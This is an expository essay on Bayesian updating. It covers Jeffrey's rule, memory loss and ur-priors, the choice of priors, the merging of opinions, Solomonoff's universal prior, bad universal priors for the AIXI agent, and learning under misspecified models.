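Jeffrey's formula is correct exactly when the experience leaves the reasoner's credences conditional on each Eᵢ unchanged, a condition he calls rigidity. If the gambler also noticed Mudrunner limping as she looked up, her credence in a win given mud would no longer be 0.7, and the formula would give the wrong answer. When rigidity holds, the formula follows from the axioms of probability and the definition of conditional probability. Others have proved that, of all the credences that meet this condition and give the Eᵢ their new values, the formula picks those closest to the old ones, on certain measures of closeness. Jeffrey thought these results support the measures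 more than they support the formula.

A defender of strict conditionalization could say that the gambler really conditionalized on something about the sky. Her odds on mud went from 2:3 to 4:1, and conditionalizing on a proposition six times as likely given mud as given no mud would have changed them by the same amount. Diaconis and Zabell worked out when conditionalization in a larger model can represent such a change of credence, and Huttegger extended their result. But the larger model may include propositions the gambler never had in mind, so its existence doesn't show that she could have used it to decide what to believe.

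### Does the order of experiences matter?

Suppose the gambler follows Jeffrey's rule. She looks at the sky and sets her credence in mud to 0.8, then reads a forecast of good weather and lowers it to 0.3. Her credence in a win ends at 0.35. If she had moved to 0.3 first and then to 0.8, it would have ended at 0.60. Under strict conditionalization, the order in which she learns two propositions makes no difference. Jeffrey's rule therefore lacks the order-independence that *Conditionalization*, a chapter written for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, treats as a very minimal condition on evidence.

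Hartry Field replied in 1978 by describing an experience by how much it changes the odds, rather than by the credence it leads to. Suppose the sky multiplies the odds on mud by 6 and the forecast divides them by 4. The gambler who starts at odds of 2:3 then ends at even odds in either order. Marc Lange later defended Jeffrey with a related point. A look at the sky that raises someone's credence from 0.4 to 0.8 would not raise it to 0.8 from every starting point, so reversing the order of the two resulting credences is not the same as having the two experiences in reverse order.

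This seems right, and the requirement can even be useful. *Jeffrey Pooling*, by Pettigrew and Weisberg, considers someone who takes her inputs from other people's opinions. If the gambler is at 40% and splits the difference with a columnist who is at 80%, and then with one who is at 20%, she goes to 60% and back to 40%. If she reads them in the other order, she goes to 30% and then 55%. Multiplying her odds by each columnist's odds gives 40% either way. The paper shows that requiring the order not to matter strongly favours multiplying odds over other ways of merging opinions, such as splitting the difference.

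David Christensen and Jonathan Weisberg both pointed out a problem with Field's reply. If the look of the sky always multiplies the odds by 6, it must do so even for a gambler who knows that she is wearing dark glasses. But her existing beliefs should affect how much the experience changes her confidence.

### The jelly bean

Weisberg turned this worry into an objection to Jeffrey's rule itself. An agent looks at a jelly bean, and its reddish appearance raises her credence that it is red. Two things seem true of her:

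- Before the look, learning that the lighting was tricky would not have changed her credence that the bean was red: P_old(red | tricky) = P_old(red).
- After the look, learning that the lighting was tricky would lower it: P_new(red | tricky) < P_new(red).

Applying Jeffrey's rule to "red" and "not red" cannot satisfy both conditions. The first condition makes tricky lighting equally likely whether or not the bean is red. The rule doesn't change the credence in tricky lighting given "red" or given "not red", so the lighting is still irrelevant to the colour after the look, which contradicts the second condition.

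Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, replies that Weisberg applied the rule where its rigidity condition clearly fails. The look changes how relevant the lighting is to the colour, so "red" and "not red" are the wrong propositions to start from. Suppose the agent begins with credence 0.5 in red and 0.2 in tricky lighting, and the look raises her credence in red to 0.8. The table compares applying the rule to "red" and "not red" with applying it to the four combinations of colour and lighting, using plausible inputs.

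| | Before the look | Rule applied to two propositions | Rule applied to four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, tricky light | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Red, normal light | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Not red, tricky light | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Not red, normal light | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Credence in red | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Credence in red, given tricky light | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

In the last column, the agent who learns that the lighting was tricky correctly returns to 0.5. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, also denies that the case is a problem for Jeffrey's rule.

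Wagner's reply answers the charge that the rule cannot represent the case. But the agent had to supply all four numbers in the last column, and Jeffrey's rule doesn't help her find them. Gallow thinks this is the real problem. What the reddish look is evidence for depends on whether the lighting is normal, and neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule provides guidance on evidence that depends on a theory in this way. He proposes a rule that does, and that reduces to conditionalization when the evidence doesn't depend on a theory.

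### Where do the inputs come from?

The same gap appears in simpler cases. Someone looks at tea leaves and becomes 90% confident that the stock market will soon collapse, though nothing she believed before supports a collapse or suggests that tea leaves predict markets. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* uses this example to show that there must be norms for how perceptual experience may change opinions. A traditional Bayesian can say that each experience comes with a proposition that any rational agent would conditionalize on, and that "the leaves look like this" lends no support to a collapse. Jeffrey's rule takes the 90% as given and adjusts her other credences to match.

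*Conditionalization* concludes that without some account of evidence, the rule looks less like a norm for changing one's mind and more like a description of how an agent stays coherent while she does it. This is a fair charge, because any change of credence counts as an application of Jeffrey's rule if one treats every possibility as one of the Eᵢ. Jeffrey admits this and says that using the rule this way is "simply to start over from scratch". The rule is useful when an experience directly changes a reasoner's credences in a few propositions and she wants to know what follows for many others, but it can't show that those initial changes were reasonable.

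### Forgetting

Jeffrey's rule does not help much with forgetting. William Talbott's example is Bill, who at 6:30 PM on March 15, 1989, is certain that he is having spaghetti for dinner. A year later he has completely forgotten what he ate. Conditionalization would keep him certain that he had spaghetti, although he can no longer recall any reason to think so. Lowering his original certainty to 0.99 makes little difference, because he hasn't learned anything that counts against his having had spaghetti. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, argues that Jeffrey's rule has the same problem on any ordinary understanding of learning, since forgetting is not a way of learning.

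Frank Arntzenius devised a case that makes it harder to defend conditionalization as a description of ideal agents, who forget nothing. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide a traveller's route there. If it lands heads, she goes by the Mountains and keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, she goes by the Sea, and when she arrives the guardians replace her memory of the Sea with a false memory of the Mountains. She knows all this. The coin lands heads, and as she walks through the Mountains she is certain that she is there. When she enters Shangri-La, her credence that she came by the Mountains should drop from 1 to 0.5, because she would have the same apparent memory whichever way she came.

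Nobody has tampered with her memory, and she has forgotten nothing. She also hasn't learned anything relevant, since she knew all along that she would arrive with a memory of the Mountains. So conditionalization requires her to stay certain.

A few philosophers accept that result. The blog post *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains* discusses whether a person's beliefs should depend only on the evidence she has now or also on the evidence she had before. Meacham reports an argument that the drop to 0.5 looks right only to people who already assume that only present evidence counts, and that believers in rules across time should not accept this assumption. Another defence is that the traveller still remembers the Mountains, and so still knows she was there. Hedden replies that she loses this knowledge at the gate, because she would have falsely believed the same thing if the coin had landed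 the other way.

There is also an accuracy argument for 0.5. The traveller can't tell the two cases apart once she is in the city, so any policy she can follow there gives her the same credence in both. Her expected Brier score before the toss (lower is better) is 0.5 if her policy is to be certain of the Mountains and 0.25 if it is to be 50% confident. Staying certain only if she really came by the Mountains would do better still, but she would need to know her route to follow that policy.

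### Repairing the rule

The most conservative repair keeps conditionalization's preservation of ratios. Michael Titelbaum, developing an idea of Isaac Levi's, considers the possibilities that fit everything an agent is certain of at both of two times. The ratios between her credences in those possibilities should be the same at both times. When the traveller reaches the city, she is certain of exactly what she was certain of before the toss, so the ratio of her credences in Mountains and Sea returns to 1:1. If Bill thought before that evening that he had a one in five chance of having spaghetti, he should return to a credence of 0.2. The principle covers what an agent should do once her certainties have changed, but not when they should change, which the person who saw the shadow also needs to know. Levi and William Harper proposed axioms for revising certainties, but Titelbaum rejects them.

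Meacham discusses a larger change, in which the agent stops updating her previous credences altogether. She has an ur-prior, a fixed probability function that encodes how she would assess any total body of evidence, and at each time her credences should be

P_now(H) = P_ur(H | all the evidence she has now).

Evidence that a reasoner has lost no longer influences her credences, because it is not part of her current evidence and the ur-prior never contained it. In Shangri-La, the traveller's evidence is the guardians' arrangement and an apparent memory of the Mountains. She would have that memory whichever route she took, so the formula gives her a credence of 0.5 that she came by the Mountains. The same formula corrects earlier mistakes in updating. Some philosophers also use ur-priors to explain how evidence already known can support a theory.

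It is less clear what an ur-prior is. If it is the set of credences that a person had before she learned anything, no actual person has one. Meacham favours treating it as representing the person's evidential standards. This view also allows her credences to change without new evidence, for example if she comes to care more about simplicity in a theory and less about unification. But if her standards can change, the ur-prior is not fixed, and she needs some reason not to change it whenever she dislikes a conclusion.

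Brian Hedden rejects rules that relate a person's beliefs at different times. His view, time-slice rationality, holds that what a person should believe now depends only on her present mental state, and that her past and future selves have no more authority over her than other people do. One of his arguments uses a teletransporter that destroys a woman in New York and creates an exact duplicate of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the original. If the duplicate in Los Angeles learns something new, we can work out what she should believe without settling that question. But conditionalization seems to require an answer, because it relates a person's credences to her own earlier ones.

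Hedden's replacement has the same form as ur-prior conditionalization, but adds that there is only one rational ur-prior, the same for everyone. He needs something like this to explain what is wrong with a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day with no new evidence. If several ur-priors were rational, the physicist could use a different one each time without breaking any rule that applies at a single time. Hedden's fallback is that being disposed to switch is irrational, though he admits that this might sometimes permit dramatic changes. As long as evidence only accumulates, his rule gives the same results as conditionalization.

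Hedden answers the Dutch book argument by comparing the agent's earlier and later selves to the two prisoners in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does what she judges best, and together they lose money, but neither is irrational. This is a reasonable answer if the argument is meant to show that the agent must update in a certain way on Friday. It is weaker against the claim that on Thursday she should plan to conditionalize, because that plan and her conditional credences belong to the same person at the same time. But Hedden can accept that claim, since it only constrains her at a single time.

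Much therefore depends on whether there is a single rational ur-prior. Hedden concedes that every attempt to pick one out with a few formal principles has failed, and suggests that the constraints are substantive, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Where such preferences conflict, he would have people hold a set of probability functions instead of choosing one. Titelbaum's principle is safer for someone who doubts that the constraints are that strong, since it gives the right answer in Shangri-La without assuming anything about which priors are rational.

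Evidence about what time it is causes problems even for people with perfect memories, because anyone who is certain at 9:00 that it is 9:00 has to give up that certainty a minute later. In the best-known case, Sleeping Beauty knows that experimenters will wake her on Monday if a fair coin lands heads. If it lands tails, they will wake her on both Monday and Tuesday, and between the two they will give her a drug that makes her forget the first waking. David Lewis argued that when she wakes, not knowing the day, her credence in heads should still be 1/2, because she has learned nothing relevant. Adam Elga argued that it should be 1/3, because she should give equal credence to heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday.

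## Where should prior probabilities come from, and does the choice matter in the end?

Hedden's theory requires exactly one rational ur-prior. The axioms of probability permit many, including some that make learning impossible. Suppose someone is about to watch a hundred tosses of a coin and gives every sequence of heads and tails the same probability. Only two of those sequences begin with 99 heads, and she thinks them equally likely. So after 99 heads in a row, her credence that the last toss will land heads is still 0.5. She is coherent and conditionalizes on every toss, but no run of results would change her prediction.

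A second observer gives equal probability to every possible number of heads from 0 to 100, and divides each number's probability equally among the sequences with that many heads. After h heads in n tosses, her credence that the next toss will be heads is (h + 1) / (n + 2), so after 99 heads in a row it is 100/101, or about 0.99. A third observer is certain that there will be exactly 50 heads, so each head she sees makes her less confident that the next toss will be heads.

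All three priors are coherent, and each would be sensible in some situation. The observer who never learns has the right credences for a coin she knows to be fair, and the one who expects 50 heads has the right credences for drawing cards from a shuffled pack of 50 red and 50 black. It is harder to say what someone should believe when she has no such background knowledge.

### Subjective and objective views

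Subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, permit every coherent prior. The usual worry is that this is too permissive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies. One is that people start with different background opinions and shouldn't be required to agree at once, as long as shared evidence brings them closer together. The other, due to Colin Howson, compares Bayesianism to deductive logic, which doesn't determine which premises to accept. Howson's comparison describes conditionalization fairly, but people also build substantive theories on top of deductive logic, and the comparison gives no grounds for criticizing an observer who still expects tails half the time after 99 heads.

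Objective Bayesians think a prior should also be free from bias. Their best-known norm is the principle of indifference, which requires equal credences in two propositions when the evidence supports neither more than the other. Someone who knows only that a die has six similar faces should have credence 1/6 in each outcome of a roll.

The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes championed, extends the principle of indifference to cases where the reasoner has some relevant evidence. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and the principle selects the most even spread that fits the evidence. Suppose a reasoner learns that a die's long-run average is 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. The principle then gives probabilities that rise from 0.05 for a one to 0.35 for a six, with each face about 1.45 times as probable as the one below it.

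Both principles require a list of alternatives to treat evenly, and the choice of list can matter more than the even treatment. Treating every sequence as equally probable gave us the observer who never learns, while treating every number of heads as equally probable gave us the one who learns quickly. Rudolf Carnap proposed a further symmetry, that swapping the names of individuals (here, the tosses) should make no difference, so that heads-heads-tails is as probable as heads-tails-heads. All three observers satisfy this symmetry, so it doesn't decide between their priors. Critics also complained that the priors in Carnap's wider programme depend too much on the choice of language.

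### Van Fraassen's square

The problem is worse for continuous quantities. Van Fraassen considers a square whose side is between 1 and 4 centimetres long, and asks how confident we should be that the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres. If we spread credence evenly over the possible lengths, the answer is 1/3. But the side is between 1 and 2 centimetres exactly when the area is between 1 and 4 square centimetres, and the possible areas run from 1 to 16. If we spread credence evenly over areas, the answer is 3/15, or 1/5, and no one can coherently hold both credences.

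Roger White replies that the fault lies in what we fed into the principle. He argues that the two judgements of symmetry already contradict each other, before anyone turns them into credences. One way to see this is to suppose that the evidence really is symmetric in both respects:

- By length, it supports a side of 1 to 2 as well as a side of 2 to 3. In terms of area, these are 1 to 4 and 4 to 9.
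- By area, it supports 1 to 4 as well as 4 to 7, since both ranges are three square centimetres wide.

It would follow that the evidence supports "4 to 7" exactly as well as "4 to 9". That can't be right, because the wider range includes the narrower one and another possibility that nothing has ruled out. So at least one of the symmetry judgements was mistaken. This is a good defence of the principle, but it doesn't tell us which judgement to give up, so it still doesn't determine a probability.

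Jaynes, following Harold Jeffreys, argued that if we have no idea of the scale of the square, our credences shouldn't depend on the unit of measurement. A side of 1 to 2 and a side of 2 to 4 differ only by a doubling of scale, so they deserve equal credence. These are the only two possibilities, so each gets 1/2. Areas give the same answer, since 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 differ only by a factor of four.

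This removes the contradiction, but only for someone who knows that her ignorance is about scale. If she learned that a worker had set the length by stopping a steadily moving saw at a random moment, 1/3 would be a better answer. The method also fails if the side could have any positive length, because it would then have to assign the same credence to each of infinitely many doublings, and those credences could not add up to 1.

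Some philosophers hold that each body of evidence permits exactly one set of credences, whether or not anyone can state the rule that picks it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view impermissive Bayesianism. It is separate from objective Bayesianism, since a person could accept the principle of indifference where it gives a clear answer and allow several priors elsewhere. A person could also believe, as Hedden does, in a single correct prior without having a formula for it. The square example is awkward for both positions, but mostly for people who hoped for a simple formula.

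### Sets of probabilities

Another response to the square is to refuse to give a single number. John Maynard Keynes imagined two urns of ten balls each, one with five white balls and five black, the other with an unknown mixture. Indifference gives credence 0.5 to drawing white from either, but Keynes thought this left out how much more we know about the first urn. James Joyce and others represent an opinion about the unknown urn by a set of probability functions, whose credences in drawing white could cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

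Someone who prefers single numbers can answer that the difference shows up in how she would respond to evidence. Suppose she draws a white ball from each urn, puts it back and shakes the urn. Her credence in drawing white again stays at 0.5 for the known urn. For the unknown urn it rises to 0.7 if she began with equal credence in each of the eleven possible mixtures. This is a reasonable answer to Keynes, but the choice of alternatives matters here too. If she had started with equal credence in each of the 1,024 ways to colour ten balls, her credence for the unknown urn would have risen only to 0.55.

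A person with a set of probabilities updates by conditionalizing every member, and this can prevent her from learning. Consider priors that work as if their owner had already seen a heads and b tails, so that after h heads in n real tosses her credence in another head is

(a + h) / (a + b + n).

Statisticians call this a Beta(a, b) prior. If the set contains every such prior, then after 60 heads in 100 tosses its predictions still range from almost 0 to almost 1, because some members are equivalent to having already observed a billion tails, and others a billion heads. Philosophers call this inertia. William Peden, whose 2024 paper on it is listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of Bayesian Epistemology*, credits the objection to White and Aron Vallinder.

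One can restore learning by including only priors for which a + b = 2. The predictions then range from 0 to 1 before the tosses and from 0.588 to 0.608 after them. The person no longer has to choose a starting credence, but she still has to choose the value of a + b, which determines how fast she learns. If she had chosen 200, the final range would have been 0.20 to 0.87.

Evidence can even make a set of probabilities less precise. Nielsen and Stewart give an example in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. A reasoner's set contains credences of 0.1 and 0.9 in a proposition G, and someone tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with G. Let A be the proposition that the coin lands heads and G is true, or it lands tails and G is false. Before the toss, every member of the set gives A probability 0.5. If the coin lands heads, A is true exactly when G is, so the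 credences in A become 0.1 and 0.9. If it lands tails, they become 0.9 and 0.1. The reasoner therefore knows in advance that looking at the coin will make her opinion about A less precise.

White treats this effect, known as dilation, as an objection to using sets of probabilities. Dilation seems less serious than inertia, because once the coin has landed, whether A is true depends entirely on G, and she never had a precise opinion about G.

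### Do priors wash out?

Disagreement about priors would matter less if enough evidence brought everyone to the same opinion. The coin is a favourable case, because someone with a Beta(1, 1) prior and someone with a Beta(20, 2) prior, who expects mostly heads, will reach nearly the same estimate after seeing enough of the same tosses.

| Tosses seen | Credence in heads from Beta(1, 1) | Credence in heads from Beta(20, 2) | Gap |
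|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.909 | 0.409 |
| 60 heads in 100 | 0.598 | 0.656 | 0.058 |
| 6,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.6000 | 0.6007 | 0.0007 |

By the last row, the disagreement is too small to matter for most purposes. But Beta(20, 2) is equivalent to only 22 imaginary tosses. Someone who began with Beta(20,000, 2,000) would still have credence 0.81 in heads after the same 10,000 tosses. For any amount of evidence, there is some coherent prior that the evidence would hardly change.

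Whether the choice of prior matters in the end also depends on what kind of process produces the data. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews results that the statistician David Freedman proved in the 1960s. For a coin or a die, a person whose prior gives some probability to every small range of biases is practically guaranteed to converge on the true one. For a process with infinitely many possible outcomes, even if her prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, the evidence may still make her more and more confident of a particular false hypothesis. Some priors avoid this, but she has to choose one deliberately.

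### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's priors over an endless sequence of observations. Suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. (Mathematicians say that Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P.) Then with Q-probability 1, as the number n of shared observations grows,

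sup |P(D | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(D | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0,

where D ranges over all events in the rest of the sequence. So the two people come to agree about the next toss, and about everything else that might happen later. If the condition holds in both directions, QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* notes, the conclusion holds under both people's probabilities. The proof also assumes countable additivity, which extends the addition axiom to infinite lists of incompatible propositions.

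The two people in the table satisfy the condition, but the observer who gives all sequences equal probability does not. If she extends this assignment to an endless series of tosses, she is certain that the long-run frequency of heads will be exactly one half, while someone with a Beta(1, 1) prior assigns probability zero to that exact frequency. After 6,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, she predicts heads with probability 0.5 and the other person with probability 0.6, and more data will not bring them together. The condition probably cannot be weakened much, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that it is essentially necessary for merging.

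The theorem covers only people who already agree about which events have probability zero, so it does not show that shared evidence resolves all disagreements between coherent people. It also puts no general limit on how long agreement will take, and their opinions may move apart along the way. In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, two polling experts consider an election in which candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party and candidates 3 and 4 to the other.

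| Candidate | Expert one | Expert two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Their credences that the first party will win are 5/12 and 7/12. When they learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won the primaries, their credences move further apart, to 1/3 and 2/3. Neither has made a mistake. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate, and the second thinks it has picked its stronger one. The coin watchers in the table can't polarize in this way over which of two biases the coin has, because they agree on how likely each result is under each bias.

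### Must a Bayesian be certain of her own success?

A related theorem concerns a single reasoner. For any hypothesis about an endless stream of data, a countably additive Bayesian must have credence 1 that, as she sees more of the data, her credence in the hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Many Bayesians have found this reassuring, but Belot thinks it is a kind of compulsory arrogance.

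His examples are hypotheses that no finite amount of data could settle. Suppose a person sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wonders whether the whole string is periodic. She gives half her credence to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates the digits, and spreads the other half over individual periodic strings. While the digits follow one of those strings, the probability that the coin would produce them halves with every digit, so her credence that the string is periodic eventually passes one half. If later digits keep eliminating the most probable remaining periodic strings, that credence falls below one half again. An adversary choosing the digits could repeat this forever, so her opinion would never settle.

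Belot calls a prior open-minded about a hypothesis if further data could always push the credence to either side of one half. He proves that the strings that defeat an open-minded prior are typical in the topological sense, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns adding blocks of digits, of any finite length, to a growing string. A property is typical if the second player can guarantee that the resulting infinite string has it. The second player can defeat an open-minded prior by adding a block each turn that pushes the credence above one half and then back below it. Yet a person with that prior must assign probability zero to the set of all strings that defeat it.

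Belot acknowledges that methods that don't use probabilities also fail on this problem. But their users can admit that these methods might fail, whereas a Bayesian is not allowed to admit this about their own method.

Critics have attacked the topological part of the argument. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argue in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that Belot's standard is self-defeating because it would require extreme prior credences about long-run frequencies. Zaffora Blando points out in *Pride and Probability* that strings in which half the digits are ones in the long run are topologically negligible, even though a fair coin produces such a string with probability 1, so topological size is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. *Pride and Probability* also identifies several natural classes of problem in which success is typical both topologically and probabilistically.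 But every sufficiently complex class includes problems like Belot's.

Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, thinks that the worry survives without the topology. He replaces endless strings with strings of an infinitely large but definite length, using mathematics that allows infinitely large and infinitely small numbers. A person who thinks the digits come from a fair coin can say in advance that her credence that the last digit is a one will be 0.5 after any finite number of observations. She can still expect to learn the long-run frequency of ones, because finite data approximate it. The usual theorem remains true, but she no longer has to expect success on every question.

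Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, gives a simpler reply, which is to reject countable additivity. The convergence theorem then no longer applies in general, and a Bayesian may be as humble as she likes. But the Blackwell-Dubins theorem also assumes countable additivity, so a subjective Bayesian who gives this reply can no longer promise in general that opinions will merge. Versions of the convergence theorem do hold for some priors that lack countable additivity, so she may keep some guarantee of convergence.

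The complaint does little practical harm, since nobody will ever need to know whether an infinite string is periodic, but it shows how little reassurance the theorem provides. Someone who is certain from the start that the digits come from a fair coin gives periodic strings probability zero. If the string is 010101 and so on forever, she will never find out, even though she was as certain as anyone else that she would converge to the truth.

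### Solomonoff's universal prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 a prior for predicting any sequence that a computer could generate. Choose a reference computer, known as a universal Turing machine, that can run every possible program. The prior probability that the sequence begins with the string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, counting each program only up to the last bit that the machine needs to read. This is also the probability that the machine would print x if someone fed it the results of fair coin tosses as its program. Short programs therefore count for much more than long ones. A 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

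The main attraction of this prior is a property called dominance. Let μ be any computable probability distribution over sequences, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that turns coin tosses into sequences distributed according to μ. Then for every string x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K) × μ(x).

So M never gives a string much less probability than the true distribution does, up to a fixed factor. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this limits the total error of its predictions. If μ is the true distribution, the expected sum of the squared differences between M's probability that the next digit is a one and μ's, over the whole endless sequence, is at most

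(K × ln 2) / 2, or about 0.35 K.

The proof starts from dominance, which implies that the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is never more than K ln 2. The expected value of this logarithm is a sum of one term per digit, and each term is at least twice the expected squared error on that digit. If the true distribution has a 100-bit program, the expected squared errors add up to at most 34.7, so the expected number of predictions that are wrong by more than 0.1 is below 3,500.

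The same reasoning works for any prior that is a weighted average of hypotheses. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the total expected squared error is at most half of ln(1/w), which is only 6.9 for a weight of one in a million. This bound answers the worry about the long run much better than the merging theorem does, although it helps only if the truth is among the hypotheses with positive weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that any prior that dominates the true distribution also merges with it in Blackwell and Dubins's sense.

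No computer can calculate M, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print x, and no general procedure can determine that. Running more programs for longer gives a total that approaches M(x) from below, but there is no general way to tell how close it is.

The old complaint about Carnap's dependence on language also applies to Solomonoff, whose prior depends on the choice of reference machine. This is a problem even for someone with unlimited computing power. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program first, so changing the machine lengthens the shortest programs by at most a constant. This protects predictions in the very long run, but the constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, someone could build a universal machine whose one-bit program prints a thousand 1s followed by 0s forever, which would make that sequence one of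 the simplest hypotheses on that machine. A person using it would confidently expect a 0 after the first thousand 1s. She would drop the hypothesis at once if she saw another 1 instead, but no bound that holds for every universal machine could have ruled out her mistake.

### Bad universal priors

A bad choice of machine does more harm when the reasoner also acts. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that places a universal prior over the computable environments it might be in and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a badly chosen prior can permanently ruin AIXI's behaviour.

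A dogmatic prior is built around any computable way of behaving, such as always doing nothing. It favors an environment that is just like an ordinary universal mixture of environments as long as the agent behaves that way, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. This punishing environment gets 1/ε times as much weight as the ordinary mixture, where ε is some small number. The prior is still universal because it gives every computable environment a positive probability.

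Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. The agent's credence in the punishing environment is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so it expects at most 0.09 from any deviation. As long as it expects more than 0.1 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. Its credence in the punishment also never falls, because the two alternatives make the same predictions until it deviates. Leike and Hutter describe a prediction task in which an agent of this kind keeps getting only a third of the digits right, when guessing at random would get half.

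Merging doesn't help here because the theorem concerns evidence that an agent actually receives, and the dogmatic agent never collects the evidence that would correct it. It learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour accurately, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

They also construct an indifference prior for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. Every program on the machine they define begins with a block of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, one bit for each step. Averaged over all such blocks, no action changes what the agent expects, so every way of behaving is optimal. They conclude that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of machine. For any computable behaviour, there is a universal prior under which it is almost the most intelligent possible.

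One could object that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, hoping that the rankings would settle into a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists. One could instead require that the chosen machine and some standard machine each imitate the other with a short program, but someone would have to choose the standard machine. This test may also exclude little, since the dogmatic machine with ε = 0.1 needs only about four extra bits to imitate the machine it was built from.

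A more practical remedy is to make the agent explore more than would be optimal under its prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp does this, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines the prior. But the agent has to try actions that it believes are very likely to be disastrous. The guarantee is also only relative to the best the agent could do from its current situation, so an agent caught in an inescapable trap can still meet it.

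## What happens when the true hypothesis was never considered?

Solomonoff's guarantee of accurate prediction requires realizability, which means that the true hypothesis has positive prior probability. The universal prior satisfies this requirement in any computable world, but no computer can calculate that prior. A reasoner with limited time has to use a shorter list of hypotheses, and she has little reason to expect the truth to be on it. An exact description of her surroundings would have to include other people, their computers and her own deliberations, and she can't work through all of that faster than it happens.

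Statisticians don't expect realizability either. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the likelihoods in a Bayesian analysis almost never exactly represent how the data arose. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the distribution the data came from.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a reasoner watches a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses: that its probability of landing heads is 0.4, and that it is 0.7. She starts with credence 0.5 in each. Every head multiplies the odds on 0.4 by 4/7, and every tail multiplies them by 2. A head and a tail together multiply them by 8/7, so the odds keep growing if half the tosses land heads.

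| Tosses, half of them heads | Odds on 0.4 against 0.7 | Credence in 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.8 to 1 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 794 to 1 | 0.9987 |
| 200 | 630,000 to 1 | 0.999998 |

She becomes practically certain of a false hypothesis. If she then sells tickets that pay $1 on heads for $0.40 each, which she considers a fair price, she will lose an average of $0.10 per ticket, and watching more tosses won't help her.

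The hypothesis of 0.4 wins because it is closer to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the coin's true probability of heads is p and a hypothesis gives it as q, the divergence is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For the fair coin this is about 0.020 when q is 0.4 and 0.087 when q is 0.7. The difference, 0.067, is how much each toss adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 0.4. The hypothesis with the smaller value is not always the one nearer the true probability. A coin that lands heads 55.2% of the time is nearer to 0.7 than to 0.4, but the reasoner would still become certain of 0.4, because 0.7 has the smaller value only when the true probability is above 55.3%.

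Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general result. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states it for a finite list of hypotheses and independent observations from a fixed distribution. With probability 1, the reasoner's credence concentrates on whichever hypotheses with positive prior probability diverge least from the truth. Berk showed that her credences may never settle if several hypotheses tie. Suppose a coin is fair, but she considered only 0.4 and 0.6 as its chance of heads and gave them equal prior probability. She would be 99% sure of 0.6 whenever heads led by 12 and 99% sure of 0.4 whenever tails led by 12, and a fair coin will produce both leads again and again.

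Leaving out the truth is therefore much worse than giving it a low prior. If she had given the fair-coin hypothesis a prior of one in a million, it would have become more probable than the 0.4 hypothesis after about 640 tosses. Jewson makes the same comparison for models with a finite number of parameters, where more data reduce the influence of the prior but generally don't repair a wrong model.

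Conditionalization also doesn't show her that both hypotheses are wrong. After 10,000 tosses with 5,000 heads, there are 1,000 more heads than expected under the hypothesis of 0.4, a gap of about 20 standard deviations. But the rule only compares the hypotheses on her list, and the other one fits even worse. A sensible statistician would notice the poor fit and look for another hypothesis, but conditionalization doesn't include that step.

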